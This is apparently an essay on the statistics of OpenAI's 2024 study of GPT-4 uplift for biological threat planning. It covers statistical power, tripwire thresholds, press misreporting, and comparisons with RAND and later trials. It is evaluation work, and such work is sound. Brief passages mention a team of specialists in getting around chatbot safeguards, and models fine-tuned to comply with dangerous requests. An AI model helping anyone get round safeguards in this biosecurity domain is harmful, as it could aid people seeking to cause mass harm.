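In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an observed gain must be at least 1.645 standard errors to be significant. If the true gain were that size, the result would be significant only half the time, because the observed gain is as likely to fall below the true gain as above it. The true gain must be another 0.842 standard errors larger to raise the chance of detection to 80%, a common target. With a standard error of 0.283 standard deviations, the smallest detectable effect is therefore (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.283, or about 0.70 standard deviations.

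The table repeats the calculation for the stricter thresholds that a Bonferroni correction would set for 10 and 50 tests.

| Threshold | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time | The same in points, if the standard deviation is 2 | Chance of missing a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 45% |
| 0.005 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 91% |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups, and an exact calculation for a t-test raises the last figure to 92%.

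OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". That is true of the tests it ran with the correction, but a single test at 0.05 could have reliably detected an effect of 0.70, which is between medium and large by Cohen's convention. OpenAI's analysis therefore worsened the problem caused by the small sample.

With the invented spread of scores above, GPT-4 would have had to raise experts' scores on a task by about 2.8 points for the gain to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant at a threshold of 0.001. A single test of average accuracy at a threshold of 0.05 would have needed a gain of only about 1.2 points for the same chance.

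*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the statistical power to show, especially if the sample is small. OpenAI did this in one sentence among its limitations. Readers would have been less likely to overlook it if OpenAI had put the detectable effect size, in points, next to the main result.

Low power also makes statistically significant effects look larger than they are. At a threshold of 0.001, an observed gain must be at least about 0.92 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gain were 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result would overstate it by more than 80%. This is one reason striking results tend to shrink in replications. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half the size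 of the originals.

The spread of OpenAI's scores is useful for planning the size of later rounds, but the observed gain is too uncertain to use. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a later round would need anywhere from ten people per group to tens of thousands, depending on where the true gain falls in the experts' 95% interval.

A better way to choose the sample size is to start from the smallest gain that would cause concern. If that were one point and the standard deviation were 2, a single test at 0.05 would need about 50 people per group for 80% power. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would take about 87 people per group.

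Some developers still run trials much smaller than this. If the 20 people in the *Beam Model Technical Report* were split evenly, the trial would have 80% power only for effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, even at a significance threshold of 0.05. The developer says "the study is not statistically significant" but uses it as one input when judging the model's risk. It is sensible to treat a weak result as weak evidence, but readers also need to know how large an effect the trial could have missed, which they can't learn from the phrase "not statistically significant".

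### Average gains and rare successes

Marcus relies on the average gain, but he also points out that it would be "huge" if even one malicious expert managed to create a deadly pathogen. A modest rise in the average can make such rare successes several times more common.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and GPT-4 raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The effect then depends on how hard the standard is to reach:

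| Share who reach the standard without GPT-4 | Share who reach it with GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 4% | 11% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8 |

OpenAI and Marcus could both be right about the numbers, because an effect that is modest for a typical biologist can also nearly quintuple the number of people who succeed at a very difficult task.

The calculation assumes that the best researchers gain as much as everyone else, which may be false. If they can already find everything they need, GPT-4 would help only weaker researchers, and the average would rise without more people succeeding. Alternatively, GPT-4 might most help people who were already close to succeeding. OpenAI found more high scorers among the experts with GPT-4, which is some evidence that it helps near the top, but the numbers were very small. A study of this size could not detect a change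 from 0.1% to 0.5%.

A high score also meant only that a participant had written a good answer. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for the later, physical steps. This is a reason to take the experts' gain more seriously than the students', since a better plan is most useful to someone who could carry it out. It also means that a fivefold increase in good plans would not lead to a fivefold increase in attacks.

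### Mild, sizeable or unclear?

OpenAI's description of the effect as "mild uplift" may well be right, since its best estimate of the gain is 0.88 points and most answers remained far from a 10. But the description is right only if the true gain is close to 0.88 points or lower and a gain of that size makes little practical difference. The data don't establish that the gain is that small. The study also didn't measure how much difference such a gain would make in practice, and OpenAI conceded that it didn't know.

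Marcus calls the overall effect "actually sizeable" and says that 0.88 points is "a lot". For this to be right, the gain has to be real, large compared with the spread of scores, and useful to someone who wants to cause harm. There is moderate evidence that the gain is real, and it is roughly large enough if a medium effect counts as sizeable. On usefulness, Marcus argues mostly from the stakes, saying that with bioweapons "even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing".

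That argument is a good reason to run a larger study, but it can't show that this effect was large. It would apply equally if the experts had gained 0.1 points, or to a better search engine. Showing that a tiny effect creates a serious risk also requires estimates of how many people would try an attack and how often a better plan would determine whether it succeeded, and OpenAI's study has no data on either.

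Walsh took a third position, that readers shouldn't treat the findings as conclusive. He pointed out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. If the standard deviation were 2, the experts' gain of 0.88 would be significant at 0.05 in a single test with 29 people per group, and at 0.001 with about 100 per group. The gain might not stay the same in a larger sample, however.

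This position needs the fewest assumptions and is the best supported. The study was still informative. If GPT-4 had raised experts' accuracy by three points, OpenAI would almost certainly have detected it, even with the strictest correction. The data make a gain that large implausible, and they favor some gain over none. They don't show whether the gain for experts was negligible or a point and a half.

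### How "not significant" became "no effect"

OpenAI's summary describes the uplift as "not large enough to be conclusive", which encourages readers to think that only the size of the effect matters. The number of participants matters too, and with 25 people per group, even a fairly large effect can be inconclusive. On the day of publication, OpenAI also posted that current models are "at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse", according to Silicon Republic. But it had tested only GPT-4, without browsing or data analysis, and only on written tasks.

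Headlines then reported a finding about answers as one about weapons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* are both about risk, which depends on much more than the accuracy of a plan. Anders' headline also refers to creating a bioweapon, but its phrase "Only makes it slightly easier" is closer to the result because it keeps the direction of the effect.

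The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* reported that people with GPT-4 were slightly more successful, but that the gain was "not necessarily significant enough to be meaningful". That phrase confuses whether chance could easily explain the gain with whether the gain would matter if it were real.

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly reported the score gains and noted that they weren't statistically significant. But it concluded that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk", is "no more risky than online search" and gave people no more information than they could find on the web. OpenAI's data support none of these claims. Calling the added risk negligible would require ruling out every gain large enough to matter, and the study couldn't do that even for written answers.

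The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* contradicts its own title. Its author correctly writes that the study wasn't powerful enough to detect small effects, but also that it shows models don't have a strong effect. The second claim is too confident for the experts, because the upper ends of the illustrative 95% intervals are more than one standard deviation, which is well above "large" by Cohen's convention.

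In a table, the academic review by Peppin and colleagues describes the result as "no statistically significant uplift", which is accurate for the tests OpenAI corrected but omits the footnote. They then conclude from this and similar studies that access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. They have other good reasons to doubt that information is the main obstacle, but the lack of significance isn't one, because these studies were too small to rule out a meaningful gain.

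*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats OpenAI's misleading "at most" in the phrase "at most a mild, non-significant uplift", though "non-significant" is fair if readers know about the correction. The review's statement that the controlled studies after the MIT classroom exercise, by OpenAI and RAND, found "limited evidence" of a substantial increase in capability is better supported, because it describes the evidence without claiming that there is no such increase.

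*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant. Its template for stating a finding has blanks for the people, the task, the comparison, the effect and its confidence interval. For OpenAI's experts, the sentence might read: "Among 50 biologists doing five written planning tasks, assignment to research-only GPT-4 plus the internet raised average accuracy by an estimated 0.88 points out of 10, compared with the internet alone, in one session of up to five hours." The confidence interval should follow the 0.88, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give one.

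## Whether the study could work as an early warning

OpenAI hoped to repeat the test on models stronger than GPT-4 and learn "with reasonable confidence" whether each one increased access to information about biological threats. The test could work as an early warning without measuring the increase precisely, as long as it detected one when it occurred.

### What a tripwire needs

An early warning system for AI models needs four things: a measure that changes before the danger arrives, a trigger level set in advance, an acceptable rate of missed dangers, and an action to take when the trigger is reached. A smoke alarm has all four, since smoke usually reaches it before fire reaches people, its maker has set how much smoke triggers it and checked how often it fails, and people know to leave when they hear it.

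The strongest part of OpenAI's study as an early warning was its choice to score written plans. People have to plan an attack before they can carry it out, so better plans should appear before successful attacks do. But OpenAI suspected that the main obstacles were laboratory access and expertise. If so, a later model could become dangerous by coaching people through practical work while barely raising scores for written plans, because the internet-only group could already find the material.

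OpenAI published the results about ten months after it released GPT-4. That delay is acceptable for a first trial of a method, but a working early warning has to come before a model's release.

The study didn't define how large a difference between groups would trigger a warning. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for concern, but it didn't say how many more people would have to reach 8 before it considered a model dangerous. It wrote that it did not yet know "what level of increased information access would actually be dangerous", and it listed setting tripwire thresholds ahead of time as an open problem. It expected the right level to change as technology made it easier to turn online information into a physical threat.

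Despite these difficulties, even a rough trigger that OpenAI revised every year would have been better than none, because people who choose the trigger after seeing a result can find a reason why the gain doesn't count.

OpenAI didn't state an acceptable miss rate either. At a significance threshold of 0.001, the strictest that its correction for multiple comparisons could imply, the study would have missed a true gain of half a standard deviation about nine times in ten.

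OpenAI said that triggering the tripwire would signal a need for caution and further testing, but didn't say which tests or how soon. The Preparedness Framework contained firm rules about deployment and development, but OpenAI didn't say which study results would put a model at which risk level, and its write-up doesn't rate GPT-4. Two people at OpenAI could therefore have looked at the experts' gain of 0.88 points and disagreed about whether the tripwire had been triggered, and nothing in the study's design would have settled the question.

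### The cost of missing a danger

OpenAI pointed out that many modern statistical methods aim to prevent false positives and p-hacking. It argued that false negatives may be much worse in tests for dangerous capabilities, because they make a tripwire unreliable. This is a good argument, but it's hard to reconcile with the Bonferroni correction, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

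A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model raises scores by half a standard deviation, and otherwise it has no effect. A false alarm costs 1 unit, perhaps a month's delay, and a missed danger costs 20. The average cost of relying on the test is:

0.1 × (chance of a miss) × 20 + 0.9 × (chance of a false alarm) × 1

With 25 people per group and a single one-sided test, the results are as follows.

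| Significance threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 91% | 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 45% | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 18% | 0.53 |

Releasing every model without a test would give an average loss of 2.00, so a study with the strictest threshold is barely better than no study. Treating every model as dangerous would give an average loss of 0.90, slightly less than testing at the conventional threshold of 0.05. In this example, the study is clearly worth running only with a looser threshold than most journals would accept.

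The 10% chance of danger and the assumption that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm are both invented, but the case against the strictest threshold doesn't depend on a ratio that high. If the chance of danger is still 10%, a threshold of 0.001 is better than 0.05 only if a missed danger is less bad than a false alarm, which few people would accept about biological weapons.

With a lenient threshold, false alarms add up as more models are tested. If OpenAI tested five harmless models at a threshold of 0.20, it would have a 67% chance of at least one false alarm, and staff might start to ignore them. It therefore makes sense to follow an alarm at this threshold with something fairly cheap, such as a second round with more participants, and to save expensive measures for models that set off the alarm again.

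### Asking whether a harmful effect has been ruled out

A significance test starts by assuming that the model is harmless and asks whether the data contradict this. A safety rule can start from the opposite assumption. OpenAI would choose the smallest gain it considered harmful, then clear a model only if the data ruled out a gain that large. This resembles the equivalence test in the previous section, but it needs only an upper limit, because a model that makes people worse at planning attacks is no cause for concern. For a study with 25 people per group, OpenAI would clear the model if:

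observed gain + 1.68 × standard error < smallest harmful gain

If the true gain is exactly the smallest harmful one, this rule wrongly clears the model 5% of the time. OpenAI would therefore be setting its miss rate directly, and could lower it to 1% with a larger multiplier.

If the standard deviation of the experts' averages were 2 points, the standard error would be 0.57 and the left-hand side would be 1.83. OpenAI could then have ruled out a harmful gain from research-only GPT-4 if it had set the smallest harmful gain at 2 points, but not at 1 or 1.5. With the same spread, the students' figure would be 1.20, low enough to rule out a gain of 1.5 points from the standard model but not a gain of 1.

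A small study makes almost any model look safe under a strict significance test, but under this rule it makes many harmless models look suspect. With 25 people per group and a one-point gain counted as harmful, OpenAI would fail 46% of the time to clear a model that gives no help. With 87 people per group, that would fall to 5%. A developer that wants to release its model would therefore have a good reason to recruit enough participants.

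Someone still has to choose the smallest gain that counts as harmful, and OpenAI said it didn't know how to do that. But a significance test doesn't avoid this choice. With a standard deviation of 2 and a significance threshold of 0.001, a gain must reach 1.85 points to be significant, so 1.85 points would in practice become the trigger level, even though nobody would have chosen that figure because of any connection to danger.

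### Which risk level the results concerned

Even with a trigger, OpenAI would have needed to know which of its risk levels the result affected. The first Preparedness Framework defined medium biological risk as "meaningfully improved assistance" that "increases ability for existing experts" to create a known threat. High risk meant assistance that "enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat.

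The experts' result was therefore relevant to the medium level. Showing that a model "increases" ability requires a comparison, which a randomised study can provide, and the experts used a model that did not refuse. But the framework was about the ability to create a threat, and the study measured written answers. The framework also didn't define how much help was "meaningful". With moderate evidence of a gain, a cautious reader could have rated GPT-4 medium and a strict one low.

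Whether GPT-4 reached the high level should have depended on the students' result, but that result was a poor test because many of the students had far more than basic training and their version of GPT-4 could refuse requests. The word "enables" also implies that people reach some standard of success, so the share who meet it matters more than the average score.

The framework rated models before and after OpenAI added safeguards. To decide whether GPT-4 required high-level safeguards, OpenAI needed to know how much an unrestricted version would help people who had basic training, but nobody measured this.

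The framework began restricting deployment at the high level, where a positive result would have delayed a launch but OpenAI's evidence was weakest. Its evidence was strongest at the medium level, where a positive result would have changed little because a medium rating did not delay a release.

### Why passing an easy test settles little

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 review of three developers' model reports, argued in 2024 that when a model is tested for dangerous capabilities, a clear failure is much more informative than a pass. A model that clearly fails a test easier than helping someone build a weapon probably can't help with the weapon, but one that passes may still be unable to. Righetti therefore judges a developer's evidence of safety by whether the test was clearly easier than the real threat and whether the model clearly failed it.

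The task in OpenAI's study was clearly easier than carrying out a real attack, since participants only had to write a plan. But GPT-4 did not clearly fail, because the data did not rule out a gain large enough to matter. The experts' scores went up, and the plausible range for the increase reached nearly two points. By Righetti's reasoning, the study is neither reassuring nor alarming.

The study could still have been useful as the first of several tests. OpenAI described it as one possible tripwire leading to further testing. A test that is triggered too easily is acceptable in that role, as long as a harder test is ready to follow it. Righetti worried that developers would keep replacing each test that models passed with a slightly harder one. Models might eventually match experts on every available test, and decision-makers might still think the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards.

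Righetti proposed first agreeing on a result that would justify those safeguards, then working backwards from it. His example was a large randomised trial in which people without expertise attempt real laboratory work, with or without AI. Such a trial would be far more convincing than a written test, but someone would still have to choose which result should trigger the safeguards. Righetti asked whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%.

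### GPT-4o and the missing trigger

OpenAI repeated its human trial in 2024 with GPT-4o and added a third group to each cohort, so that some novices as well as some experts used a research-only version. This provided the missing evidence about novices using unrestricted models. The *GPT-4o System Card* rated the model low risk, concluding that it did not advance biological threat creation enough for a medium rating.

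The published results are hard to reconcile with that rating. Righetti read the card's chart as showing that novices passed 20–30% of the time with only the internet and 50–70% of the time with GPT-4o, while experts with only the internet passed 30–50% of the time. If he is right, novices with GPT-4o did at least as well as experts without it.

His figures are approximate because the card presents the pass rates only in a chart. Its text also omits the number of participants and the criteria for a pass. But a rise of that size would be hard to attribute to chance even in a small trial. If each group had 25 people and the number who passed a task rose from 6 to 15, Fisher's exact test would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01 before any correction.

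OpenAI may have had good reasons for the low rating. It may have set an undemanding standard for a pass, or thought that even excellent written answers wouldn't help a novice much in a laboratory. OpenAI doesn't explain the rating in the card, so readers can't tell what result would have produced a medium rating. A doubling of novices' pass rates apparently wasn't enough.

OpenAI handled persuasion better in the same document. It tested whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions and compared the results with "pre-registered thresholds", set in advance. The model's voice output stayed in the low range, but its text output marginally crossed into medium, so OpenAI raised the persuasion rating to medium. The document mentions no such thresholds for biology.

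### From a human trial to an automated test

The next model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and OpenAI rated it medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI had concluded from other tests, without repeating the human trial, that o1-preview could help trained experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

OpenAI based its argument that the model was not high risk partly on three multiple-choice tests related to laboratory skills. Righetti checked the model's results on them. His employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, had funded the first and third tests in this table.

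| Test | o1-preview's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 81% | About 79% for experts with internet access |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 69%, for a nearly finished version | OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Working out the results of DNA cloning experiments | 39%, for a nearly finished version | 60% for experts, 20% for guessing |

The model clearly fell short of experts only on the cloning test. But that test might be harder than some of the work a novice would need help with, so that result is less reassuring. Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could. OpenAI was developing a hands-on laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before that study had finished. The model had done well on an easier test before the harder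 one was ready, which is the weakness of relying on a series of tests.

OpenAI kept using questions about the five stages but stopped giving them to people. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an automated version of the test for two models that anyone can download and modify. A model answers the questions alone, and a version of o1-preview without safeguards grades the answers. OpenAI compared the grader's judgments with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric in response. It had not reported such a check for the automated grader in the January 2024 study.

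OpenAI can run the automated test on many versions of a model without exposing another group of people to sensitive material. It can also test a model much more aggressively. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to comply with dangerous requests and browse the web, and gave it extra training on biological data from experts. This imitates a skilled and determined attacker better than a student spending three hours with a chatbot does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even this version did not reach the high level.

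But the automated test no longer measures what OpenAI set out to measure in 2024, which was how much a model helps people beyond what they can find on the internet. OpenAI found that the versions of gpt-oss it had trained to comply, and several competing models, could combine information across all five stages. Without scores from people using only a search engine, it's impossible to tell whether the models would give anyone an advantage. The system card for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched a few weeks earlier, reports scores above 20% for every stage, but these have the same limitation.

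Testing the model without human participants also leaves out the effects of how people use it. They may fail to ask the right question, trust a wrong answer or skip a search that would have worked better. They may also notice an error and get a much better answer by following up, which was OpenAI's original reason for using human participants.

These effects can be very large. Righetti noted that GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats in results OpenAI published with o1-preview. A month earlier, OpenAI had published the chart in which novices using GPT-4o seemed to pass 50–70% of the time. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between, so part of the gap could be artificial. In the later trial by Zhang and colleagues, however, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. No simple adjustment can therefore turn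 a model's own score into an estimate of uplift.

OpenAI still compares models with people on some other tests, but more cheaply, by having experts take the same tests. In one test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. For a newer test, OpenAI recruited 12 experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold" for models. That threshold is much closer to a proper trigger level than anything in the 2024 study, but with only 12 experts, it depends heavily on two or three people's scores.

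The result can also depend on which expert score is used. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, all the models in the gpt-oss card beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Neither comparison shows how much a model helps novices, because a model that scores below an expert may still be a great help to someone who knows very little.

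### High ratings without a human trial

In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as having high biological and chemical capability. By then, the company defined "high" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and activated the safeguards that came with it.

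OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already close to the high level and that ChatGPT agent was a little better. Recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold. This reasoning is much closer to asking whether a danger has been ruled out than whether it has been proved, and it fits OpenAI's 2024 argument about false negatives far better than the Bonferroni correction did.

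The point about small steps also applies to human trials. Suppose five models each raise people's scores by 0.4 points more than the one before, with a standard deviation of 2. A trial comparing each model with its predecessor, with 25 people per group, would detect a given step only about one time in six, even at a significance threshold of 0.05. OpenAI could easily find nothing significant at most steps while the total gain reached 2 points. A tripwire therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, even if a comparison with existing models is more relevant to a particular release.

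The overview in the ChatGPT agent card lists seven biological tests, none of which is a randomised comparison of people with and without the model. The closest is a set of "expert deep dives", in which seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from related fields, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgment, partly because some of its errors could delay people by months.

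These are informed opinions about uplift, not measurements of it. OpenAI had relied on a similar method to test how much o1, the full version of o1-preview, could help people design new threats. OpenAI reported that experts rated 22 of the 34 scenarios medium risk, 12 low and none high. Experts can notice dangers that a fixed rubric would miss, but without a control group, they have to imagine how far a novice would have got with a search engine.

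The record for GPT-5 is less clear. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI internally flagged the model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI reportedly lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives also reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

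That concern about refusals is legitimate, since false alarms do cause problems. But The Decoder doesn't say what evidence led to the lower rating. If its report is right, the case shows why the rule for cancelling an alarm needs as much thought as the rule for raising one. A company under commercial pressure can withdraw a warning more easily if it never wrote down what would justify withdrawing it.

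By July 2026, OpenAI was applying the high level for biological and chemical risk to all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

No trial like the 2024 study is known to have triggered any of these higher ratings. OpenAI gave other reasons for rating o1-preview medium and ChatGPT agent high. The human trial of GPT-4o did inform a rating, but a low one. Human trials may still work as tripwires, since OpenAI never published a result that would have set one off.

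### Tests for models that already beat the experts

A different problem with automated tests is that recent models have passed the human scores used to interpret the results. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, compares them with specialists on difficult questions about biology and laboratory work. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the most capable GPT-5.6 model scored higher than any human expert on all of these knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had.

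OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives its score on a virology test as about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test but lower on two others, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in ability. The expert baseline can't serve as an early warning on such a test because models passed it some time ago. The test can still measure differences between models, but not whether those differences matter to someone using them.

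OpenAI has responded with new kinds of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out several that he had not seen before:

- A model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't look up the answers.
- A model develops new computational methods for prediction problems in biology. The grading covers both the accuracy of the method and its novelty.
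- A model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance, including recovering from mistakes.
- Two experts in pandemic science use a version without safeguards to look for new or unpublished ideas about threats, starting from simple, open-ended prompts. They found the model weak at this.

These tests cover some of what the 2024 study left out, especially new threats and practical work. The study tested whether GPT-4 would help a person find and organise existing knowledge, whereas most of the new tests address a different danger, which is what a model can do with little or no human help. That is sensible to measure as models become more independent, but it doesn't replace evidence about how much they help a novice.

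OpenAI still has no trigger level for at least one of them, the simulated laboratory work. In a passage that Turner quotes, it says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. It had reported much the same problem with its human study almost three years earlier.

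## How the result compares with other trials

OpenAI's study had 25 people per group, so its results are consistent with a wide range of possible effects. Other trials could narrow that range, but each differed from OpenAI's in an important way, such as its participants, tasks or model. A different result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's.

### RAND's teams of planners

The closest comparison is the RAND exercise, which came out in the same month and tested chatbots from the same period. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play attackers and write a complete plan for one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, while OpenAI's participants worked alone for up to five hours. In every scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot.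 RAND used two chatbots but did not name them, calling them LLM A and LLM B.

Four biology specialists graded the plans for biological feasibility, and four security specialists graded them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 to 9. RAND combined the two grades into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalises plans with uneven grades. A plan with grades of 3 and 3 scores 3.0, while one with grades of 5 and 1 scores 2.2.

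The main result of the exercise covers 12 teams, although accounts of it usually mention 15. The eight teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and the four with only the internet scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to carry out.

This result is too imprecise to show that the chatbots didn't help. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The upper end is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, more than most estimates of the gain among OpenAI's experts. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a 0.22-point difference would take ten times as many teams. They still concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack. Their more cautious statement,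 that the results could not disprove a risk, fits the data better.

With so few teams, one team can change the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the chatbot teams would have trailed by 0.56 points instead of 0.22.

### The teams RAND added

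RAND also gave chatbots to three teams with different skills, all working on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so these rankings don't show whether the chatbots helped or hurt them.

RAND added the last team partway through, after others had struggled to get useful answers. Its members were experts at getting around a model's safeguards, and their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Walsh describes this as almost double the score of the corresponding teams. That is true of the two ordinary chatbot teams in the same scenario, which averaged 2.81. But the internet-only team, which is the baseline for measuring uplift, scored 3.57, so the lead over that team was closer to 50%.

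Even that lead is uncertain. The team finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, during which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. With a similar drop, the plan would have scored about 4.7, below the best ordinary team's 5.11.

The team's skill with chatbots may not have mattered much either. After reading the chat logs and talking to the members, Mouton and colleagues credited the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. (Walsh says this research was about language models, but the RAND report describes it as biology research.) The result is therefore weak evidence that expert users get far more out of a model. It more strongly suggests that a team's members can matter more than its tools, which makes a small trial hard to interpret.

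### Did OpenAI and RAND really disagree?

OpenAI suggested several reasons why its study saw signs of a gain and RAND's did not. OpenAI's study gave experts a model that didn't refuse, had more participants, used a different scoring rubric, and assigned short tasks to individuals rather than one long task to teams.

Refusals probably played some part. LLM A declined many detailed questions, and most of its teams said they had to use ordinary searches instead. OpenAI's students, whose version of GPT-4 could also refuse, gained much less than its experts. But LLM B discussed attacks more readily, and its teams did worse, scoring 0.56 points below the internet-only teams. Some of them spent a lot of time checking its answers. The gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25), but it doesn't support the idea that a model that refused less would have changed RAND's result.

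The difference in scoring could matter more. OpenAI's graders gave credit for correct steps in answers to narrow questions, whereas RAND's experts judged whether a whole plan would work. RAND's combined score could therefore miss help with one part of a plan. The teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility and 0.50 lower on biological feasibility, but only 0.12 higher overall. None of these differences was statistically significant.

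Teams and long deadlines may both leave a chatbot with less to add. RAND tried to give each ordinary team at least one member with biology experience and one with language model experience, so members could fill gaps in one another's knowledge. The teams also had time to find information themselves that a chatbot might have supplied in minutes. One team said its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. This explanation is reasonable, but OpenAI's data offer little support for it, because GPT-4 saved participants in the OpenAI study no measurable time and nearly all of them finished early.

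Sample size is a different kind of explanation, because recruiting more people makes an estimate more precise without making the effect larger. The simplest explanation is that the studies may not disagree. A true gain of 0.4 standard deviations, for example, would fit both sets of data. The studies' conclusions differ more than their evidence does. Neither study found a significant difference in its main tests, but OpenAI wrote that its model "may increase" experts' access to information, while RAND wrote that planning was beyond the models.

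### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2026. They tested novices instead of experts or experienced students, gave them several newer models at once, and used difficult questions and coding tasks with checkable answers instead of open-ended written plans.

The trial had 57 participants. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025. Participants had 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice tasks and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

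The researchers report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval an odds ratio, so 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Adjusted accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models, rising from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain.

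The low starting point made a large ratio possible. In three of the sets, people had to pick every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. The gain wasn't only a result of strict grading, because novices with models also came closer to the right answers when the researchers gave partial credit.

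The comparison with experts is less convincing. The novices with models outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on tests such as the virology one. The extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

Models didn't help on only one set, a long virology task on which people without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, a model adds little when people already have the right source. This may also have been the case in OpenAI's study, where detailed instructions were easy to find online. The evidence is weak, though, because the task had only about 15 participants and the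 researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The trial can't show whether OpenAI underestimated GPT-4, because the researchers used better models, less experienced people, harder questions and more time, and any of these could explain the larger effect. Better models probably explain part of it, since OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, which kept the five stages of the 2024 study, also seems to have found a large gain among novices.

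### A small pilot in the laboratory

None of these trials tested whether people could do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that did. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience each attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024.

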